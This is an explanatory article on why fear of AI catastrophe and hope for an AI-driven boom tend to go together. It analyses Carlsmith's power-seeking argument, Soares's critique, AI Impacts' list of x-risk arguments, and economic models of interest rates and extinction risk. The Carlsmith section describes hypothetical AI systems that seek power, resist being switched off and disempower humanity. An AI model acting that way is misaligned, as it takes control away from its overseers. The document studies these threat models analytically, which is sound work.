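# Why belief in AI catastrophe and belief in AI's transformative power come together

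## The two beliefs and what links them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise take human thought, such as writing, programming and research. Forecasts of its future vary widely, but two beliefs are common. One is that AI could cause a catastrophe for humanity as a whole, up to and including extinction. The other is that AI will become powerful enough to transform the world, and many who believe this expect the change to go very well, with unprecedented growth in productivity and wealth. The same people often hold both beliefs, even though the first is gloomy and the second is usually hopeful. Growiec and Prettner (2026) note in *The Economics of p(doom)* that the heads of three AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI, have put the chance of AI doom at roughly 10 to 25% while continuing to build the technology.

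Much of the explanation is logical, because the argument for catastrophe depends on AI becoming very powerful. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, reduces that argument to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. A capability premise is a claim that AI will become very powerful, or will do so by some date, and a danger premise is a claim that powerful AI would cause harm, for instance because it pursues goals nobody intended. Longer arguments have the same structure. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument, as restated in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), begins with systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, then turns to the goals such systems might have.

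The arguments for an AI catastrophe and an AI-driven boom both need the premise that AI will be highly capable, but only the catastrophe argument needs the premise that such AI would be dangerous. So people who come to fear AI through that argument have normally accepted its power, though others may accept its power and see no reason for fear.

### Terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the idea for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, and described several ways AI might qualify. It might do the whole job of human scientists in developing some epoch-making technology. It might perform, at a similar cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016. AI-based surveillance or weapons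 might also bring about a change on that scale. None of this requires a machine with the full range of human abilities. Karnofsky wanted a term broader than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches or beats people at most or all cognitive work, or superintelligence, which far exceeds people in virtually every domain.

Growiec and Prettner define "transformative AI" differently, as machines that can do every economically valuable task better than humans, unaided, which puts it somewhat above AGI. In April 2026 they observed that some prominent people thought AGI had already arrived, while the economic transformation had not. A person's AI timeline, their estimate of when AGI or transformative AI will arrive, can shift by years because the question used a different definition, even if their opinion of the technology hasn't changed.

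An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future or of most of its potential, though definitions differ here as well. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of the ability to make meaningful choices. They exclude a world in which AI systems rule politically but people still run their own private lives. Their time horizon is a few thousand years.

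P(doom) is a half-joking name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), there is no standard method for calculating it, and people include different outcomes under "doom". Growiec and Prettner interpret individual estimates as typically referring to human extinction within this century. But some people estimate the probability of catastrophe by a stated date, while others estimate it assuming that advanced AI arrives. The second number, the conditional risk, can be many times larger.

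The looser phrase "powerful AI" can mean whatever level of ability an argument needs. Cappelen and colleagues call a system extremely powerful if it has the capabilities required to threaten humanity's survival, while economists define power by the work that machines can do. A program that designed lethal pathogens and did little else would meet only the first definition. The two definitions still overlap a lot, because Cappelen and colleagues do not require superintelligence. They argue that millions of human-level systems, in charge of large parts of the economy and of weapons, could be enough. The optimists also expect more or less this kind of economy, run by millions of human-level systems.

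### The formula

For any given date:

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI arrives) × P(catastrophe, given that it arrives) + P(catastrophe from weaker AI)

All four probabilities refer to the same date. The last term covers routes to catastrophe that don't require powerful AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates accidents and misuse, such as the creation of new pathogens, from the more prominent scenario of AI with its own goals, which typically assumes AGI or something more capable. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes another possible route, in which smaller harms accumulate until society collapses.

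Multiplying the first two terms does not assume that they are independent. The multiplication rule holds as long as each later probability is conditional on the earlier events, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out about its own, more detailed chain of probabilities. The product can be wrong if someone estimates the second probability without conditioning on the first event, or for a different event or time span.

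The great benefit has the same first factor:

P(great benefit) = P(powerful AI arrives) × P(no catastrophe, given that it arrives) × P(great benefit, given arrival without catastrophe)

If we ignore weaker AI for now, the benefit formula simplifies to *b* × (*a* − *c*), where *a* is the chance of arrival, *c* is the chance of catastrophe, and *b* is the share of safe arrivals that turn out splendidly. The difference *a* − *c* is the chance of arrival without catastrophe.

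Catastrophe through powerful AI can therefore never be more probable than the arrival of powerful AI. A person who gives the catastrophe 20% must give powerful AI at least 20%, and a person who gives it 95% must be almost certain that powerful AI will arrive. A person with a low P(doom) may think powerful AI is likely or unlikely. This simple version also treats catastrophe and benefit as mutually exclusive, so a person who is 95% sure of catastrophe can give at most 5% to a good outcome.

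Growiec and Prettner have published a close relative of this formula, with the conditional risk broken into steps. Their tree of outcomes begins with the chance that transformative AI emerges within a set period (p1). Next comes the chance that AI then takes over the main decisions in society (p2), then the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing (p3). Finally there is the chance that an AI whose goals started out well cannot correct them when circumstances change (p4). Doom can come by either of the last two steps:

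p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

The fork in the tree over whether transformative AI emerges represents the shared first factor. If transformative AI never emerges, the tree contains no AI extinction risk and no substantial acceleration of growth, only "more of the same".

The same tree shows that P(doom) alone reveals little about what someone expects from AI. If all four probabilities are one half, P(doom) is 19%. If arrival is certain, takeover is 80% likely and each of the last two failures is 10% likely, P(doom) is 15%, nearly the same. But the chance of what Growiec and Prettner call cornucopia, in which AI takes over, has good goals and keeps them, is 6% in the first case and 65% in the second. These numbers are illustrative, because Growiec and Prettner knew of no study that had asked experts for the four probabilities separately. To match the 0.38% estimate of superforecasters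 (generalist forecasters with a proven record on short-range questions), they set arrival at 20%. To match a still lower estimate, 0.01%, they set arrival at 50%, so the person less worried about AI is the one who thinks its arrival more likely.

The survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues divide into the same two groups. In the first, humanity survives because scientific barriers or a worldwide ban stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. The capability premise is then false, and the benefits that depend on it don't arrive. In the second, humanity survives because powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying it, or because people can reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. The benefits then remain possible. So two people who are equally confident that AI won't cause a catastrophe can disagree about whether to expect the boom.

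### One warning and two listeners

Suppose a person gives powerful AI a 30% chance of arriving by some date, and a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe if it does. Suppose also that half of the arrivals without catastrophe bring the great benefit. If we ignore weaker AI, then out of a hundred equally likely futures, powerful AI doesn't arrive by that date in 70, ends in catastrophe in 6, brings the great benefit in 12, and arrives but does neither in 12.

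This person now hears a warning from someone they trust and raises their estimate of the chance of catastrophe to 20%. How should their other opinions change?

The textbook rule for changing one's mind, conditioning, covers the case where a person becomes certain of something, and a warning seldom makes anyone certain. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey worked out a rule for the halfway case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* retells Jeffrey's example of a gambler who knows that a horse called Mudrunner does unusually well on muddy courses. Heavy clouds make the gambler more confident of mud, though not sure of it. The gambler should then raise the odds on Mudrunner, while leaving alone their opinion of how the horse would run on mud and how it would run on dry ground. In symbols, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* gives it, if the probability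 of E changes to q, the new probability of any other claim H is

q × P(H, given E) + (1 − q) × P(H, given not E)

with the old conditional probabilities on the right-hand side. The idea is to depart from one's earlier opinions no further than the new one demands.

Let E be the catastrophe, and let its new probability q be 20%. Every catastrophic future in the example contains powerful AI, so the chance of arrival given catastrophe is 100%. Of the 94 futures without catastrophe, 24 contain powerful AI, or about 25.5%. The new chance of arrival is therefore 0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.255, about 40%. The listener has heard only about a danger but now considers powerful AI much more likely. The benefit becomes less likely. It occurs in none of the catastrophic futures and in 12 of the other 94, so its new probability is 0.80 × 12/94, about 10%.

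A second listener hears the same warning and reasons that AI must be further along than it looked if serious people talk like this, but that people this worried will also take precautions. This listener also raises the probability of arrival to 40%, but cuts the risk of catastrophe given arrival to 5%. The overall probability of catastrophe falls to 2%, and the probability of benefit, which is half of the remaining 38%, rises to 19%.

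| | Arrival | Conditional risk | Catastrophe | Great benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 30% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Listener who raises catastrophe to 20% and changes as little else as possible | 40% | 49% | 20% | 10% |
| Listener who accepts the power and doubts the danger | 40% | 5% | 2% | 19% |
| Listener who accepts the power and keeps the old conditional risk | 40% | 20% | 8% | 16% |
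| Listener who accepts the danger and keeps the old chance of arrival | 30% | 67% | 20% | 5% |

Belief in power rises in every row but the last, where it stays the same. Belief in the benefit ranges from 5% to 19%, depending on which premise the listener took from the warning. The probability of the benefit is *b* × (*a* − *c*), so it rises only if arrival gains more percentage points than catastrophe does. For a listener who ends up at 20% for catastrophe, arrival would have to pass 44% before the benefit rose above its original 12%.

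Real listeners might well pass it. Jeffrey's rule applies when the only direct effect of an experience is on one probability, here that of catastrophe. According to the *Bayesian Epistemology* entry, critics find the rule too rigid because it holds the conditional probabilities fixed when background beliefs may also be changing. In the example, it fixes the chance of powerful AI in futures that go well at about 26%. But a warning about AI usually comes with claims about what the newest systems can do, which are evidence that powerful AI will arrive in safe and unsafe futures alike. A listener who raised the probability of arrival to 60% and of catastrophe to 20% would put the benefit at 20%, well above where they started. So the arithmetic can't settle whether frightening people about AI also makes them hopeful about it, because that depends on what they think the speaker is an authority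 on.

### Three ways the beliefs can travel together

If people who fear AI also tend to expect great things of it, one explanation is that both beliefs assume AI will become very powerful. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert statements into three camps and finds roughly the pattern this explanation predicts. The "dominance" camp expects the first actor to build superintelligence to gain overwhelming power. The "extinction" camp expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence. These two camps largely agree on how fast and how far AI will progress, but disagree about whether its makers can keep it under control. The "replacement" camp expects AI to take over many human tasks without radically new capabilities, and expects neither extinction nor a decisive military advantage. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that the camps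 overlap and that many experts hedge, but none of the three camps expects both modest AI progress and extinction.

People outside the argument have noticed the common ground too. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that both utopian and dystopian visions treat AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They reject this shared premise, though they say AI may be as transformative as electricity.

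Timelines can also link the two beliefs, even among people who agree about the danger. Suppose two forecasters both think powerful AI would have a 20% chance of causing catastrophe if it arrived, but one puts the chance of its arriving by 2050 at 80% and the other at 30%. Their estimates of catastrophe by 2050 would be 16% and 6%. If they also agreed that half of the safe arrivals would go extremely well, their estimates of that outcome would be 32% and 12%. Across a group of such people, the two estimates would rise together, and the correlation would come entirely from timelines. If the question were about 2150 instead, by which time both forecasters think arrival is nearly certain, their answers would be almost the same.

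The date AI arrives also affects the conditional risk. AI that arrives in 2049 has only a year to cause a catastrophe by 2050, which lowers the risk by that date. But a short timeline may raise the risk in the longer run because it leaves less time to prepare. Growiec and Prettner list short timelines and racing between companies among their reasons for expecting trouble in giving AI the right goals. Estimates of the benefit also depend on the deadline, and an economic boom may take longer to show up in the figures than a disaster would.

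The remaining link is social and doesn't depend on an argument connecting the two beliefs. People join communities, read what others there read and trust whom others trust, so they can adopt several opinions together. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they clustered around two outlooks, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent, in a debate that had begun to turn tribal. Self-selection can also skew survey samples. Karnofsky worried in 2016 that people who respond to surveys about AI timelines may be unusually enthusiastic about the technology and so lean towards early dates.

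Heninger (2022), in *Against a General Factor of Doom*, suspected that each person first settles on an overall level of gloom and then bases their answers to specific questions on it. The suspicion arose from a survey of climate experts. Those who expected severe damage and had little faith in current efforts to cut emissions were more opposed to geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, though one might expect them to be keener on a backup plan. Heninger listed nine questions about AI, including how soon AGI will come, how hard it is to teach a machine values and how hard good governance would be to enforce. Answers to a few pairs of these questions should correlate, but it would be surprising if answers to all nine did. Heninger admitted to having only an impression, not good evidence, that they do among AI safety researchers. A spot check of random pairs of answers from a survey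 of machine-learning researchers found no visible correlation, though that was a different population.

Communities may reinforce each other as well as divide. Kulveit (2023), in *Talking publicly about AI risk*, thought the ideas around AI doom and those around the race to build AGI were to some extent symbiotic, so that attention to either helped the other spread. *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?*, a post that took up this remark, cautions that whether talk of doom helps the race along is a separate question from whether the doom is real.

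The three links should produce different patterns in data, so it may be possible to tell them apart. If the correlation comes from beliefs about when powerful AI will arrive, it should weaken when forecasters answer for a distant year or are asked to suppose that powerful AI has already arrived. Supposing arrival also removes the effect of the shared premise, because everyone must then accept it. The remaining disagreement is about danger, so people who are more fearful should be less hopeful. If fear and hope still rise together under that supposition, or if opinions on logically unrelated matters are also correlated, the likelier cause is people's social circles.

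## Carlsmith's argument for catastrophe, premise by premise

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out the argument for catastrophe at length and puts a probability on every step, so a reader can count how many of the steps an optimist about AI would also accept. Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker for which Karnofsky had defined transformative AI. The argument covers one kind of catastrophe, in which people build AI systems with flawed objectives, the systems seek power over people to pursue those objectives, and humanity permanently loses control. It does not cover catastrophes that people cause by misusing AI.

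Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware), which have three properties. Their capabilities are advanced, meaning that they outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They make plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world. And they are strategically aware, meaning that this model is good enough for them to predict what would follow from gaining or losing power. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plans its moves but is not strategically aware, because it models only the game.

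The combination is worrying because power helps with almost any goal. A system that understood this might try to get more computing power or to stop people from switching it off. It could therefore actively resist efforts to control it, unlike radioactive contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't resist.

### The six premises

Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true. All of them concern the period up to 2070.

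| Premise | Probability | Running product | Does the case for great benefits need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | Yes, at least the advanced capabilities |
| Incentives: people have strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% | Yes, though the systems need not be planners |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | No |
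| Damage: some deployed systems do seek such power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | No |
| Disempowerment: the power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | No |
| Catastrophe: this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | No |

Carlsmith's 65% for feasibility was a personal forecast that drew on other people's work. A model by Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, put the chance of transformative AI by 2070 above 65%. The median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was a 54% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. Experts surveyed in 2017 gave a median chance above 30% or above 50%, depending on how the surveyors asked the question, that machines would outdo human workers at every task by 2066. Anyone who expects great benefits from AI needs a similar premise about feasibility,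 and possibly a stronger one, since a boom may require machines that can do nearly all work.

The two arguments come closest at the incentives premise. Carlsmith expects people to build APS systems mainly because they would be useful, so the argument for danger includes the claim that AI will be valuable. People can have an incentive to build systems that plan even if they don't want the planning for its own sake. If people want tables, and the only tables anyone can build are flammable, then they have an incentive to build flammable tables. Likewise, planning may come with the most efficient way to build a system that does valuable work. Later in the argument, expected profit is also a reason companies might deploy systems they can't fully trust.

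An optimist still doesn't have to accept all of this premise. Translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to require a system that plans, and a collection of specialised systems might do everything people want. Most of Carlsmith's 20% doubt about incentives comes from this possibility. AI could then make people very rich without APS systems playing much of a role.

The case for benefits doesn't need any of the other four premises, but an optimist can still accept some of them. The first one an optimist could reject is that alignment is difficult. Carlsmith expects it to be very hard to give a system exactly the right objectives, because machine learning searches for systems that score well on measurable tests, and developers don't directly control or understand the objectives that result. But training hard against power-seeking might do much to prevent it, ordinary testing should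 expose many bad systems, and companies that release them risk lawsuits and public anger. Weighing these considerations, he gives the premise a 40% probability.

An optimist could accept the damage premise. A trillion dollars is about the damage from six Hurricane Katrinas, and Covid-19 cost the United States alone $16 trillion, by one estimate in Carlsmith's report. An economy growing rapidly because of AI could lose a trillion dollars and keep growing. Carlsmith's doubts about the premise come partly from expecting smaller accidents first, which might frighten people into fixing the problem. But he worries that many companies and governments will have access to the technology, that some will be careless, and that the careful ones will feel pressure to keep up.

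Disempowerment is harder for an optimist to accept. Carlsmith gives it 40%, because losing a trillion dollars is far less than losing everything, and a badly shaken world might still recover. Someone could accept even this premise and reject only the last one, believing that a future run by AI systems would be good. They might think that very intelligent minds converge on good goals, or that the systems would be conscious and happy. Carlsmith thinks the first idea is weak if it relies on minds being drawn to whatever is intrinsically right, and gives the last premise 95%.

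### With and without the danger

The six probabilities multiply to 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Suppose a reader accepts feasibility and incentives at Carlsmith's original figures and rejects the other premises. This reader expects no catastrophe from power-seeking AI, but still makes a forecast that most people would find astonishing, a 52% chance that by 2070 people will be able to build systems that outdo the best humans at things like science and strategy, and will have strong reasons to build them.

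A reader who accepts the whole argument expects about 5 of those 52 futures in a hundred to end in catastrophe and the other 47 not to. If half of the futures without catastrophe among the 52 bring the great benefit, as in the earlier example, then a reader who rejects the danger gives that benefit a 26% chance, and a reader who accepts the danger gives it 23%. Accepting the danger lowers the chance of the benefit by less than three percentage points. Doubting AI's power lowers it much more. Someone who puts feasibility at 10% and keeps Carlsmith's other figures gives the benefit less than a 4% chance.

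The danger premises alone multiply to 9.9%, which is the conditional risk for a reader already certain of feasibility and incentives. Greater confidence in AI's power could therefore barely explain the 2022 revision by itself. It is just possible, because Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit the premises exactly, but it seems more likely that his estimate of the danger went up as well.

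These figures are all imprecise. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all six premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and the central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on Carlsmith's mood and which considerations came to mind that day. Carlsmith also admits that the people available to discuss these risks are mostly friends and colleagues, heavily selected for being worried about them, and that the correction for this is hazy. So the social link partly shapes the numbers in even the most explicit argument for catastrophe.

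### Does the long chain mislead?

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, thinks 5% is much too low and blames the argument's multi-step format. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares calls the problem the multi-stage fallacy. People like to look reasonably uncertain, and if they give each step a probability of about one half, three steps lead to 12.5% and six to about 1.6%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% is suspiciously close to the geometric mean of those two figures.

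Soares's deeper complaint is that the later probabilities should be more extreme. If the first few steps of a prediction have come true, whatever made them come true will probably make the later steps come true too. He thinks someone who has fully imagined a world in which alignment proved hard and companies deployed dangerous systems anyway should be quite sure what happens next.

Carlsmith anticipated some of this. An appendix shortens the argument to three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and the result is still about 5%. It also restates the argument in terms of survival, so that humanity survives if any one premise fails. Soares thinks this repeats the bias, because listing many ways to survive raises the estimated chance of survival, just as listing many requirements for doom lowers the estimated chance of doom. He offers an argument that lists requirements for survival instead. Perhaps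 humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers work on it seriously and competently. At 50%, 75% and 60%, that gives a 22.5% chance of survival.

In replies printed alongside these comments, Carlsmith points out that people might well survive without all three. Some arguments really do require many things to happen. The chance of being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery, is small however you word it. The skill is in dividing an argument where it naturally divides, and Carlsmith thinks this one has at least two parts, since AI has to arrive and then everyone has to die of it. Three premises seem close to the minimum. Carlsmith does concede that he considered raising the disempowerment figure, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage may tend to be the same worlds in which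 people lose control entirely.

That reply seems right about the structure, but it doesn't justify the particular numbers. How much the objection matters depends on whether one hidden factor, such as general human incompetence, would make several danger premises true together. Carlsmith doubts that the difficulty of alignment has much to do with how soon AI arrives or how well society responds.

Soares's off-the-cuff estimates for the six premises are 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. The three-premise version comes out at 77%, and Soares suspects both totals are too low. Soares has a slightly different kind of system in mind, so the comparison with Carlsmith is rough, but most of their disagreement is about danger. Soares gives feasibility and incentives together 85%, and Carlsmith gives them 52%. For the remaining four premises, Soares's estimates multiply to 81%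 and Carlsmith's to 10%. So Soares thinks AI is considerably more likely to become powerful, yet gives only a 16% chance that it does so without catastrophe, against Carlsmith's 47%. Most of Soares's hope of survival comes from the chance that AGI takes longer than expected.

Soares later made the case to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book's central claim is that people will by default lose control of superhuman AI if it is built. The "it" in the title is more powerful than an APS system. The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, describes it as AI smarter than humans at everything, which Yudkowsky and Soares think OpenAI and other companies are trying to build now. The book therefore accepts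 the companies' view of what AI could become.

The book uses a stronger form of the same capability premise, but its title states the premise only as an "if" and gives no date. A reader could agree with the title and still believe that nobody will ever manage to build such a thing. A reader who thinks the companies will succeed, and accepts the rest, must think the great benefit is very unlikely. Yudkowsky was already this pessimistic by April 2022. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, describes his post from that month, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, in which he announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy because humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem.

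### Ten arguments, sorted by the AI they need

Carlsmith's premises cover only one route to catastrophe. In 2024, Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart gathered ten arguments in AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* and asked readers to vote on them. Several describe the same disaster using different concepts, as AI Impacts warns, so the number of arguments doesn't show how likely disaster is. Most of them still depend on very capable AI.

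| Argument | How it goes | Does it need very capable AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Competent non-aligned agents | AI agents with goals that are bad for people become competent enough to win power | Yes |
| Second species | People dominate other animals through superior abilities, and AI will have abilities superior to people's | Yes |
| Loss of control via inferiority | AI makes much better decisions than people, so people hand most decisions over | Yes |
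| Loss of control via speed | AI makes events move too fast for people to steer them | Yes, enough to speed up technology and society |
| Human non-alignment | AI gives some people the power to create a future that others would find catastrophic | Yes, even if it obeys them perfectly |
| Catastrophic tools | AI helps people to develop or obtain other dangerous technologies | Partly |
| Powerful black boxes | Developers don't understand how their systems work, and powerful systems can go wrong on a huge scale | Yes |
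| Multi-agent dynamics | AI intensifies competition that leaves everyone worse off | No |
| Large impacts | AI will change a great deal, and large changes raise the chance of large risks | It needs large effects, however they come about |
| Expert opinion | Well-placed people give catastrophe a substantial probability | It makes no claim about capability |

Someone can accept the claims about capability in these arguments without accepting the claims about danger. One objection AI Impacts lists against the second species argument is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles, yet it isn't clear that elephants have dominated beetles.

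Catastrophe from human non-alignment requires almost exactly the future optimists expect, in which the AI does what its owners ask. The danger is that people with different values would ask for very different things. Given unlimited power, a utilitarian might fill the world with efficient machines for producing pleasure, a deep ecologist might return it to nature, and a Christian might invest in magnificent churches. Each could regard the other two futures as a radical loss. The obvious objection is that this applies to anything that gives people more power, not only AI.

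The large impacts argument also begins with something close to the definition of transformative AI. Its premise about danger is only the general rule that big changes bring big risks, which is too broad. Stopping the world's electricity production would also have enormous effects, but nobody calls electricity producers an existential risk.

The link is weaker for arguments about catastrophic tools. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* describes four versions of the argument, which need different kinds of AI. In one version, large projects have until now needed many willing workers, which has held back plans that most people would refuse to join, such as genocide. AI that could replace those workers would remove this obstacle, and forecasts of an economic boom depend on the same kind of AI. In another version, some technology gives small groups enormous destructive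 power without giving anyone else a defence. A program that could only design pathogens might be enough for that.

People who worry about dangerous tools often expect the benefits as well. AI Impacts quotes a 2023 statement by Amodei that AI may bring extraordinary insights across many sciences, which would revolutionize technology and also greatly widen the set of people able to wreak havoc. The standard reply to the argument, that AI would speed up defences along with weapons, works best if AI is good at most kinds of thinking. A narrow tool might help an attacker and do nothing for anyone else, so weaker AI gives less reason for hope about this danger.

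The multi-agent argument requires the least advanced AI. In one example from AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics*, a shopping tool compares prices so well that only the cheapest seller survives, and employers who treated their workers decently can no longer afford to. In another, competition pushes companies to use AI to find pesticides whose harms are harder to trace back to them. Neither example requires AI anywhere near human ability. But neither outcome is close to extinction, and AI Impacts says it knows of no case in which the outcome would be that bad. AI might also reduce some destructive competition. Arms races depend partly on uncertainty about who will win, and AI could give rivals better information about who is ahead.

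Expert opinion is the one argument on the list that could make someone afraid of AI without their forming any view of how capable it will be. In the version AI Impacts posted for discussion, median members of several groups, including AI researchers and forecasters, often put the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment between 0.4% and 5%. The experts presumably have powerful AI in mind, but the person trusting them may not. A weakness of the argument is that most of these groups have no demonstrated skill at forecasting, and AI Impacts knows of none that has shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years away.

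## Economic models that put an AI boom and extinction side by side

Carlsmith's optimists and pessimists both expect powerful AI to change almost everything, and in standard economic models both groups should save less now. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses this to test what investors believe. If investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term interest rates would be very high, whether they expected AI to make everyone rich or to kill everyone. A later version is titled *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*.

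The paper covers two extreme cases, in which AI either raises world economic growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. The pairing came from personal experience as well as theory. In an interview recorded in March 2026 (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026), Halperin described debates with friends in San Francisco who expect one of these outcomes very soon.

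### Why hope and fear both raise interest rates

The real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. Suppose someone is deciding whether to lend $100 for a year. They are a little impatient, so they want 1% extra just for waiting. If they also expect to be 30% richer next year, money will matter less to them then than it does now, and they want about 30% more to make up for that. If instead they think there is a 5% chance that nobody will be alive next year, they want about 5% more, because they may never get to spend the repayment. When everybody feels this way, lenders are scarce and the interest rate rises. Roughly:

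interest rate = impatience + yearly extinction risk + (curvature × growth)

Curvature measures how fast extra money loses its value as people get richer. At a curvature of 1, someone who consumes twice as much gets half as much good from an extra dollar, and at a curvature of 2, a quarter as much. The table uses a curvature of 1.

| What people expect | Impatience | Yearly extinction risk | Growth | Interest rate |
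|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary future | 1% | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| An AI boom | 1% | 0% | 30% | 31% |
| Ordinary growth and a serious danger | 1% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| A smaller boom and no danger | 1% | 0% | 7% | 8% |

The last two rows describe very different futures but have the same interest rate, so a high rate alone doesn't show which future investors expect. Share prices aren't a clear guide either. The prospect of extinction lowers share prices today because extinction would make shares worthless. A boom would raise companies' future profits, but it would also raise the interest rate at which investors discount those profits, and Chow and colleagues show that the second effect can outweigh the first.

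The link between growth and interest rates can also fail. If AI brings kinds of goods that don't exist yet, people might be much richer and still badly want more money to buy them. If people mainly care about consuming more than their neighbours, a boom that lifts everyone equally doesn't make an extra dollar less valuable. In both cases a boom doesn't change the interest rate, but extinction risk still raises it, so a high rate would be evidence that people fear extinction. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Uncertainty pushes rates down, because people who don't know whether AI will make them richer or poorer save in case it makes them poorer.

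The link shows up in data on ordinary growth. Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds, whose yields measure the real interest rate directly, from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. When these yields were higher, the economy tended to grow faster over the following 10 to 20 years. Forecasts collected in 89 countries gave similar results. But no country in the data had anything like 30% growth, so the prediction for an AI boom relies on theory.

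In their original post of January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They argued that either transformative AI was probably a long way off or financial markets were badly wrong. By March 2026 the American 30-year real rate was 2.75%. Halperin called this the highest in 20 or 25 years, but far below what it would be if investors agreed with his friends about AI.

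This is good evidence that investors aren't confident of either outcome, but much weaker evidence that they think both unlikely. The formula applies to people who are sure of their future. Suppose investors see a 10% chance of extinction within 30 years and otherwise expect an ordinary future. At 3% interest, a promise of $100 in 30 years is worth about $41 today. The chance of extinction lowers that by a tenth, to $37, which implies an interest rate of about 3.4%. A 10% chance of 30% annual growth over the last ten of those years has almost the same effect, because $100 would mean so little to people that rich. So investors could see a 10% chance of either extinction or a boom, and the interest rate would rise by only about a third of a percentage point.

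### How much danger a boom could justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) uses the same assumptions about the value of money to work out how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for a boom. Jones starts from the link described earlier, that a boom and extinction "are correlated", however likely each may be.

In Jones's first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction. Jones admits that he made up the 1%. To weigh the growth against the risk, he uses the value Americans typically place on a year of life, about $250,000, which is roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of losing something worth six times consumption is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so in this model society should go ahead with AI.

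As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to what they consume. Once it is worth ten times consumption, the expected loss from extinction equals the gain from growth, and the society should stop. At a curvature of 1, this takes 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and humanity has run a 33% risk of extinction. At a curvature of 2, the society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has been 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss is 12% of consumption from the start, which exceeds the gain, so the society should never begin, even at a curvature of 1.

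The second model treats extinction as a one-time risk that people take when they adopt the AI. Jones then varied what they could gain.

| What AI brings | Highest acceptable extinction risk at curvature 1 | At curvature 2 | At curvature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model: 10% growth, with a 1% risk each year | 33% | 4% | 2% |
| Single gamble: 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Single gamble: infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
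| Single gamble: 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 27% |

(The single gambles use 1.01 in the first column, which is almost the same as 1.)

The accepted risk falls so sharply because, at any curvature above 1, even infinite consumption can make a year of life only so good, and Americans are already fairly close to that limit. Living longer has no such limit, because a second century of life is as good as the first. If AI doubled life expectancy from 100 years to 200, it would be worth a risk of more than one in four, even at high curvature.

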